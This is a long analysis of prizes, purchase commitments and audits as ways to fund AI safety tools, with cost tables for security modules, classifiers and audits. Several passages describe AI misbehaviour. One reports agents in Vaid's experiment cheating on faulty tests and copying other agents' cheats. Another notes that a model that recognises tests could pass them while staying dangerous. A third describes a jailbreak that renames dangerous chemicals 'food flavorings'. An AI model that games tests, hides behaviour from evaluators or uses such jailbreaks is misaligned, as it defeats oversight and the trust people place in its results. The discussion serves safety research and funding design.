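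Training a model to hide a behaviour may leave traces unrelated to the behaviour itself. A tool that detected those traces would pass the test but miss a dangerous tendency that a model had learned in ordinary training. There are no confirmed answers against which to check a tool's findings about such tendencies. Vaid, for instance, used a small open model to look for an internal signal of permission to cheat. On a scale where 1 meant that someone had told the model cheating was allowed, the signal averaged 0.49 when the model had seen an accepted cheat and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. The margins of error overlap. The difference might reflect how the model understands permission, but a funder could not check that before paying.

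Delaney thinks some interpretability problems suit prizes but worries that the field could change direction within a year. Delaney's example is the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. A contract for better sparse autoencoders would soon have looked dated, but one for finding hidden behaviours would have let suppliers change methods. The EA Forum essay's proposed bounty for "a verified circuit" has the same weakness, because it pays for one style of explanation whether or not the explanation helps anyone find a problem.

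### Audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels that a funder could use in a contract. The lowest, Level 1, is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Level 1 roughly matches what outside testers already do, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A funder that paid for Level 1 would therefore get little new.

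A better specification would give auditors access to confidential records on security, internal use of AI and safety decisions, and require a verdict on each of the company's main safety claims. A second auditor could repeat a random sample of the checks. The company's security staff could also switch off a safeguard without telling the auditors and see whether they notice.

A company could still choose easy claims for the auditors to check, and auditors who want repeat business might accept them, so the funder should choose both the claims and the auditor. The procedures might last for years, but the findings could be out of date when the company releases its next model.

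An audit is mostly skilled work and doesn't need an invention. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. A funder that knows which auditors are capable could hire them directly. An advance commitment to buy 50 audits would mainly help persuade new firms to recruit and train people.

### Alignment itself

Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. Suppose, for example, that a funder offers $1 billion for a training method if the resulting model never attempts sabotage in 100,000 secret tests. Even if the tests perfectly represented real use, a clean result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model attempts sabotage in fewer than about three of every 100,000 tasks. A model that handled 100 million tasks a day could still do so about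 3,000 times a day. A model that could tell when it was being tested could also pass every test and remain as dangerous as it was before the training.

Narrower benchmarks are easy to satisfy by accident. EA Forum users once discussed a prize for high scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. The benchmark favours questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so a different model could score higher just by making different mistakes, without being more honest. A team could also train its model on the answers.

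The LessWrong essay describes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model has some property, as what would be the most obvious fit for pull funding. A computer can check such a proof, and the proof stays valid for the model it describes. But the funder would still have to choose a property that makes the model safe. If it chose badly, it could end up paying for a valid proof that is useless for safety.

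### Asking experts to decide

If nobody can write a test for success in advance, a funder can ask experts to judge the entries. Delaney describes a grand prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, that would be paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high confidence that someone had solved alignment. The panel could reject an entry that met the letter of the rules but missed their purpose, and it could reward an approach that nobody had imagined when the contest began.

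Delaney doesn't favour a single prize at the end, because progress will probably come in many small steps. An annual award for the best safety papers would reward those steps, and could exclude staff at the leading AI companies, who care less about cash prizes. But judging takes time from experts who could be doing the research, and entrants may learn to please the judges instead of solving the problem.

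Leaving the decision to a panel would give investors another reason to hesitate. A company can test its product against a written specification before spending more money, but it can't know what a panel will think in five years. The LessWrong essay describes an XPRIZE contest in which several teams met the objective criteria they were given but then failed a subjective judgement, and nobody won the grand prize. A panel with complete discretion brings back the hold-up problem, since the funder can refuse to pay after the work is done.

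One of Delaney's readers proposed spreading the decision over many juries. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would look back and each give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well that year. The 100 awards would total $1 billion, with the last paid in year 20. Later juries would know more about which work had mattered, and no single jury could ruin an entrant's chances. But entrants would have to wait a long time for most of the money and guess the views of jurors the funder hadn't yet chosen.

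Experts may be more useful before the contest than after it. They could spend several months looking for flaws in a draft specification, then finalize it so that suppliers know the rules. During the contest, a panel could reject a product only if it published a working demonstration of how the product fails. That would protect the funder from most attempts to game the specification without letting judges reject products on taste.

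### What a commitment for a security module would cost

Suppose a company is considering developing a small security module that seals a server and limits its outgoing data. Development costs $60 million and has a 50% chance of success. Each module costs $400 to make, and AI labs will pay $500. To break even on average, the company must earn $120 million above manufacturing costs if it succeeds.

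If the labs buy 200,000 modules, their payments contribute $100 each, or $20 million. The donor has to provide the other $100 million, which is a top-up of $500 a module. If they buy only 50,000, their payments contribute just $5 million. The donor then has to provide $115 million, or $2,300 a module. In general, if D is the cost of development, p the chance of success, N the number sold, P the price the labs pay and c the cost of making one module, then

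top-up = D ÷ (p × N) − (P − c)

This assumes that there is one supplier, that it knows how many modules it will sell, and that money later is worth as much as money now. The table first discounts later payments and then allows for more than one supplier.

| Situation | Modules sold | Top-up per module | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 200,000 | $500 | $100m |
| Smaller market | 50,000 | $2,300 | $115m |
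| Three-year wait for the money, at 12% interest | 200,000 | $743 | $149m |
| Two suppliers, which share the market if both succeed | 200,000 | $700 | $140m |

Adding a second supplier raises the chance of getting at least one module from 50% to 75%, if the two projects fail for unrelated reasons. It also makes each company's sales less certain, so both need a larger top-up.

The size of the market hardly affects the total fund, but it greatly affects the top-up per module, which the donor has to fix in advance. If the donor promises $500 and the labs buy only 50,000 modules, the company earns $30 million above its manufacturing costs and loses the other half of its $60 million, even though its product works. If the donor promises $2,300 and the labs buy 200,000, the donor needs $460 million unless it capped the fund.

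The donor also has to decide what counts as a unit, and should pay per chip protected rather than per module so that companies don't lose money by improving their designs. With one module for every eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 modules, and 200,000 modules would equip 16 such clusters. A better design might protect a whole rack of 72 chips with one module. The same cluster would then need only about 1,400 modules, and a company paid per module would collect about a ninth as much.

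When the fund runs out, the labs can keep paying $500, because that price already covers the manufacturing cost. The donor should write it into the contract as a tail price, or the supplier could raise it once the labs depend on the module.

### What AI labour changes

All these sums are based on development being expensive, and AI may change that. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, without anyone offering a prize.

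The LessWrong essay argued that AI researchers do well when they can measure gradual improvement, and worst on problems with a clear goal and no known method, which are the problems that best suit prizes. The mathematics results are evidence against this. If a safety problem has a precise test that a computer can run, a funder could first pay for computing time to see what an AI system finds, then offer a prize for whatever it couldn't do. Faster zero-knowledge proofs are a good candidate, since the goal is a number and checking a proof takes little computation.

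Cheaper research would also make existing commitments too generous. If AI cut the cost of developing the security module from $60 million to $20 million, the top-up needed would fall from $500 to $100, and the fund from $100 million to $20 million. If development cost $10 million, the labs' own payments would be enough. But a donor that had already signed a contract at $500 would still owe up to $100 million. Donors could avoid this by making shorter commitments, or by asking suppliers to bid for the lowest top-up shortly before production. AI will probably reduce the cost of design more than the cost of factories, tamper tests and installation, so purchase commitments should stay useful longer for hardware than for software.

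Judging may become the expensive part of a prize. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents in teams that weren't told this and had no teammates' work to look at. Prize rules contain much the same statement. Encouragingly, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the shared record went on to cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats.

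Suppose a contest receives 1,000 entries written by AI, of which ten are genuine and 990 exploit a flaw in the test. A reviewer as good as Vaid's would let through about six of the cheats. If it also approved all the genuine entries, human experts would have to read only about 16 entries, but more than a third of those would be cheats. A real safety product would probably be harder to review than Vaid's short programs, which all had the same kind of faulty test.

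Organisers can reduce the cheating too. When a note said that the test was faulty, the share of agents copying a cheat fell from 86% to 44% for one model, but only from 95% to 81% for another. Organisers should therefore announce a flaw as soon as they find it and correct the test. They could also keep entries secret until the deadline so that one team's trick doesn't spread, but this would stop teams from learning from each other's honest work. A refundable deposit on each entry would discourage people from submitting thousands, and organisers could waive it for entrants who can't afford it.

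## Who would use cheaper safety tools, and who would pay for them

A subsidy for a safety tool helps only if price is what stops AI developers from using it. Some safeguards are already so cheap that price can hardly matter. Others take up developers' time, which a donor can't give back.

### A safeguard that became cheap without a subsidy

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic defends against jailbreaks with classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous material. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules, or constitution.

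Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but used a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It still raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Those drawbacks limited where Anthropic could use it, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor.

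Anthropic's old classifiers checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic first built a new classifier that read both together. It more than halved the number of successful attacks, but it needed 50% more computing, which made the system more expensive to run.

The saving came from using that classifier less often. A much simpler program, called a probe, now looks at the calculations Claude makes while it writes an answer. Claude has to make those calculations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the expensive classifier. If the probe adds a cost of a₁ to every exchange, the classifier costs a₂ and the probe passes on a share s, then

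added cost = a₁ + s × a₂

A classifier that reads every exchange would add about 36% to the cost, which is one and a half times 23.7%. If a free probe passed one exchange in 40 to the classifier, the added cost would be 0.9%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar result, a 40-fold saving over reading everything, and Anthropic puts the final added cost at roughly 1%.

| Version | Added computing cost | For a lab that spends $1 billion a year running its models |
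|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | $237 million |
| Classifier that reads every exchange | About 36% | $356 million |
| 2026 system | About 1% | $10 million |

The 2026 system also refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. These are Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly weapons.

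Nobody offered Anthropic a prize for making classifiers cheaper. The lab in the table would save $227 million a year, so an extra $20 million from a donor would hardly have changed its plans. But only a lab that has already decided to use classifiers would save that money. Pull funding would therefore make more difference where labs have not yet adopted a safeguard than where they already pay a lot for one.

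General progress in AI also lowers the alignment tax, but only for safeguards that don't have to keep up with the models they monitor. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a lab spends $20 million this year monitoring a model. If the same quality of monitoring is good enough next year, it will cost about $1.5 million. But if the next model is better at hiding what it does, the lab will need a stronger monitor and may spend $20 million again.

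### Delay

In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors most internal and external uses of its models.

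OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls critical. It paused part of the work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

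A subsidy for safety tools does little to offset the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $500 million a month, and safety work delays it by three months. The delay costs the lab $1.5 billion. Free monitoring software worth $20 million would make up for just over 1% of that.

A better tool could shorten the delay. If it cut safety tests from six weeks to two, the lab would save almost a month, worth nearly $500 million, so the lab itself would gladly pay for the tool. The rest of the delay may come from fixing what the tests find, or from waiting until managers are confident enough to go ahead.

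OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The company has proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing. If rivals had to stop at the same points, a careful lab would lose less by stopping.

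### Selling to a few labs that build their own tools

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they make much of their own safety software. Anthropic developed its own classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the November 2026 announcement of Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

An invented example shows why this is a hard market for an outside company. Suppose a start-up could develop a monitor for $30 million and then copy it for almost nothing. Each of six labs could build a monitor for its own models for $8 million, so none would pay the start-up more than that. Once the start-up had spent its money, each lab would bargain the price down to $4 million, halfway between the cost of a copy and the cost of building its own. The start-up would collect $24 million, less than it had spent, so it never begins. The six labs then spend $48 million building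 six monitors, when one would have cost $30 million.

A donor could rescue the start-up with a top-up of $1 million per lab, or $6 million in total. The labs would save $24 million. But all six would have had a monitor anyway, so the donation would only save rich companies money they could easily afford to spend.

Now suppose three of the labs value a monitor at only $2 million and would otherwise go without. After bargaining, they each pay $1 million, and the other three still pay $4 million each. The start-up collects $15 million, and the donor has to add the other $15 million, or $5 million for each lab that gains a monitor. Whether this is good value depends on how dangerous those three labs' models are. The donor would also have to know which labs wouldn't build their own monitors, and every lab would have a reason to say it was one of them.

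The labs also control access to their models. Anthropic's cheap probe reads Claude's internal calculations, which ordinary customers can't see. An outside company could develop a similar probe on a model with public weights, but it couldn't test the probe on Claude without Anthropic's permission. A funder could get labs to promise access before it announces a commitment, much as countries had to show they could deliver a vaccine before joining the pneumococcal AMC. Without that promise, a supplier could meet the specification and still have no buyers.

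A lab can't assess itself independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They have far more access than a customer does, although OpenAI chose them.

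Suppliers may find more customers among the businesses that use AI. Thousands of firms could buy a monitor for their customer-service or coding agents, and in Tsoy's model, competition pushes such firms to spend on preventing errors that hurt them. A market of that size might not need a donor. But a product designed to stop embarrassing mistakes might not catch an AI model trying to escape its developer's control.

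### What other industries needed

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. In each case, the people who set up the rules believed market forces alone wouldn't make firms protect themselves properly.

Some security rules were introduced because one careless electricity company can destabilise a grid that many companies share, and others because an attack on a chemical plant can hurt people who have no dealings with its owner. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical plant. Other rules protect patients' records or government secrets that a firm holds.

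AI labs have some of the same problems. A thief who wants a powerful model only has to break into the least secure lab that has one, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the lab. Mitch and colleagues also point out that labs may see security as a cost that slows them down, and may invest less in it if they think their rivals aren't investing.

They compare four ways to improve security at AI labs. The last column of the table follows from whom each approach would cover.

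| Approach | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Who would have to buy or build the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High | Every developer of high-risk models |
| Approval for selling AI to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium | Developers that want government customers |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low | Developers that want the certificate |
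| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Nobody |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which existing rules had produced the best security, because firms publish little about their security performance. They also interviewed few people who currently worked at AI labs. So the review is good evidence of why earlier regulators stepped in, but weaker evidence that a particular rule would work for AI.

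Enforced standards would create a market without a top-up, as Frontier hopes climate policy will do for carbon removal. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements may favour large companies and keep small ones out. Under such standards, donors could make better use of their money by subsidising approved tools for small developers only, while the biggest labs paid full price. That would weaken one of the main objections to the standards and avoid subsidising firms that can afford to comply.

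Liability can also create demand for safety tools. If a lab faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion court judgment, it should be willing to pay up to $10 million a year for something that removes the risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots, which makes it hard for a lab to estimate what it might owe and decide how much to spend on safety.

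### The agreement to hire auditors

The United States has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it, and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month. They will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White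 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Six large companies now need an auditor, which may help the audit market more than a subsidy would have, because price was probably never the obstacle. Suppose an audit takes ten people six months, and each person costs $300,000 a year. That is $1.5 million per lab, or $9 million for all six. If delaying a model costs $500 million a month, each lab's fee equals the cost of about two hours of delay.

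The agreement is less likely to bring in new suppliers, because four weeks is enough time to hire an existing firm but not to build a new one. A promise to buy a set number of audits every year until 2031 would have given new firms more reason to hire and train people.

The labs will also choose their own auditors, who may go easy on them to keep the work. A donor could choose and pay the auditors instead, or every lab could pay a fee to a common body that assigns them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and gets much of its money from their fees.

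State law could make some of this demand steadier. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

### The new philanthropic money

People who became rich from AI could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year over the next few years, the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator wrote in an August 2026 Center for Global Development (CGD) post. The director argues that some of the money should go to pull funding and lists commitments the Accelerator has already designed.

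| Target | Size of commitment | The Accelerator's estimate of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that work against many viruses | $3.5 billion | More than $1,000 of benefit per dollar |
| Covid-19 vaccine that works against all variants | $4.7–6.4 billion | More than $100 per dollar |
| New uses for generic drugs in the US | About $1 billion per use | Saves money |
| Vaccine that cuts methane from livestock | About $700 million | More than $12 per dollar |
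| Test for sepsis in newborn babies | $60 million | $39 per year of healthy life |
| New uses for drugs against neglected diseases | $30–50 million per use | Varies |
| Sensors for safe drinking water | About $12 million | Less than $200 per year of healthy life |

The whole list comes to about $10–12 billion, with more than 80% for the first two items. None of it is for AI safety, which is unsurprising given how hard it is to write a specification for most safety tools. A laboratory can test whether a drug stops a virus from multiplying, but there is no comparable test for whether a model is aligned.

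A donor who wanted to add an AI safety tool could easily afford it. The security module in the earlier example needed a fund of $100–149 million in most cases, about 1% of the Accelerator's list. The whole list would cost between a tenth and a third of one year's giving. But an AI safety commitment would have to compete with the other items, and no one has made a comparable estimate of its benefits. The estimates in the table come from people trying to raise money for these projects, so a donor has reason to treat them with some caution too.

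Past fundraising gives less reason for optimism. In the 17 years since the pneumococcal commitment, funders have launched only a handful of AMCs. The Accelerator never tried to raise the $3.5 billion for the antiviral drugs because it thought the sum was too large. Only the sepsis test and the water sensors are open to donors, and both still need money. Five governments gave most of the $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, and the Gates Foundation gave the remaining $50 million, or about 3%.

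### A bank for advance commitments

The same post proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, write standard contracts, arrange independent tests and pay the winners. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal vaccines. It and similar development banks could do the same for other products that help poor countries, but a security module for American data centres would be outside their purpose. An AI safety prize has already collapsed along with its funder, so suppliers would have good reason to want a trustworthy institution in charge.

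A bank might also be able to make more promises with the same money. Suppose it offers $100 million for each of ten products, and each has a 20% chance of success. The expected bill is $200 million. A cautious bank would hold $1 billion in case all ten succeed. If the projects succeed or fail independently, $500 million, enough for five successes, would cover the bill about 99.4% of the time.

That assumption is dangerous in AI safety. A new model that is much better at research could help all ten teams finish in the same year, and the bank would then owe twice what it has. Suppliers who foresaw this would trust its promises less, which would defeat the bank's purpose. The CGD post doesn't propose that a bank hold only part of what it promises, and a bank that covered AI projects should probably hold the full amount.

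### Governments

The US government has recently become more interested in pull funding. In *Science*, a report to President Trump, the director of the White House science office calls pull mechanisms "powerful and underutilized" and recommends prizes and AMCs as part of a wider mix of research funding (Kratsios 2026).

This is a recommendation and commits no money. Its examples are driverless vehicles, energy storage, private spaceflight and reading burnt Roman scrolls, and none of them concerns AI safety. Kratsios also praises the $10 million spaceflight prize for triggering "hundreds of millions" of dollars of spending by competing teams. As the evidence on prizes showed, such totals include money the teams would have spent anyway.

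The UK has gone further with AI hardware. In November 2025 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a commitment of up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British start-ups, modelled on the government's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. The government would be a first customer for chips that meet a set performance standard. The aim is to help British industry, but the method would also work for safety. A government already writing a standard for chips could also require tamper-resistant records of how they are used, and pay a little more for chips that have them.

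Governments can also create demand without a special fund. In the second approach that Mitch and colleagues compare, a developer would have to meet security standards before government departments could use its models. American cloud companies already go through a similar process. The government would buy AI it wanted anyway, and developers would pay for the safety tools from their earnings.

### Is it cheaper to pay later?

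Delaney's case for paying later, while the donor's investments grow, holds only if the donor's money grows faster than the entrants' money would.

The point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the research costs C today and takes T years. The entrants, or whoever lends to them, want a yearly return of e, and the donor's investments grow by f a year. The prize must be at least C × (1 + e)ᵀ, so the donor has to set aside

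C × ((1 + e) ÷ (1 + f))ᵀ

today. The table uses research that costs $10 million, takes three years and is certain to succeed. A grant would cost the donor $10 million.

| Donor's return | Return entrants want | Prize after three years | Money the donor needs today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $13.3 million | $6.1 million |
| 30% | 30% | $22.0 million | $10 million |
| 10% | 10% | $13.3 million | $10 million |
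| 10% | 30% | $22.0 million | $16.5 million |

If entrants want a return of 12% a year, the donor's investments would have to grow by 41% a year over three years, or 29% a year over five, to produce the twofold gain that Delaney suggests. AI shares have sometimes grown that fast, but nobody can count on it.

The entrants' return is likely to be high as well, because investors could buy shares in AI companies instead and will want at least as much from a safety start-up. If the donor and the investor can buy the same shares, the advantage disappears. Delaney's argument works best for a donor who holds early shares in a lab that outsiders can't buy. It also works for salaried researchers who can do the work without borrowing, though they are more likely to write a paper than to manufacture a security module.

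Keeping the money in shares also makes the promise less reliable. Suppose a donor backs a $100 million prize with $150 million of AI shares. If the shares fall by 60%, only $60 million is left to pay the winner. A serious AI accident could bring the share price down just when the safety tool was most needed. Putting safe government bonds in escrow would fix this, but then the donor's money would grow slowly and paying later would no longer be cheaper.

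### Donors with a stake in the labs

Much of the new money will come from people who work for AI companies or own part of them, and some researchers may worry that accepting it would hurt their reputation. Delaney thinks a prize can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because winners don't owe the donor anything if the donor gives the money to an independent organisation and outside judges apply clear rules.

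A purchase commitment creates another conflict of interest, because the donor's own company may be one of the customers. In the example with six labs, a $6 million donation saved the labs $24 million without making any of them safer. A donor who owned shares in the labs would get some of that money back. The amount would be small for most donors, but outsiders could fairly call the donation a subsidy for the donor's own industry.

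The bigger danger is that funders could skew the specification. If a lab's founders pay for a monitor and help write the test, they might sincerely prefer a monitor that works well with their own models, is hard for a rival to install and never delays a release. A monitor that sometimes forced a lab to stop using a model might be more valuable to everyone else but much less welcome to the founders. Independent experts should therefore write the test as well as judge the results, and the product should have to work at several labs.

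Labs should also pay part of the price. In the vaccine model, even a small payment by the buyer protected donors from paying for a useless product. AI labs should pay much more than the 20 cents that poor countries paid for a dose, since they can afford it. If a lab won't pay even the cost of running a monitor that a donor has developed for it, the donor learns that price wasn't what kept the lab from using one.
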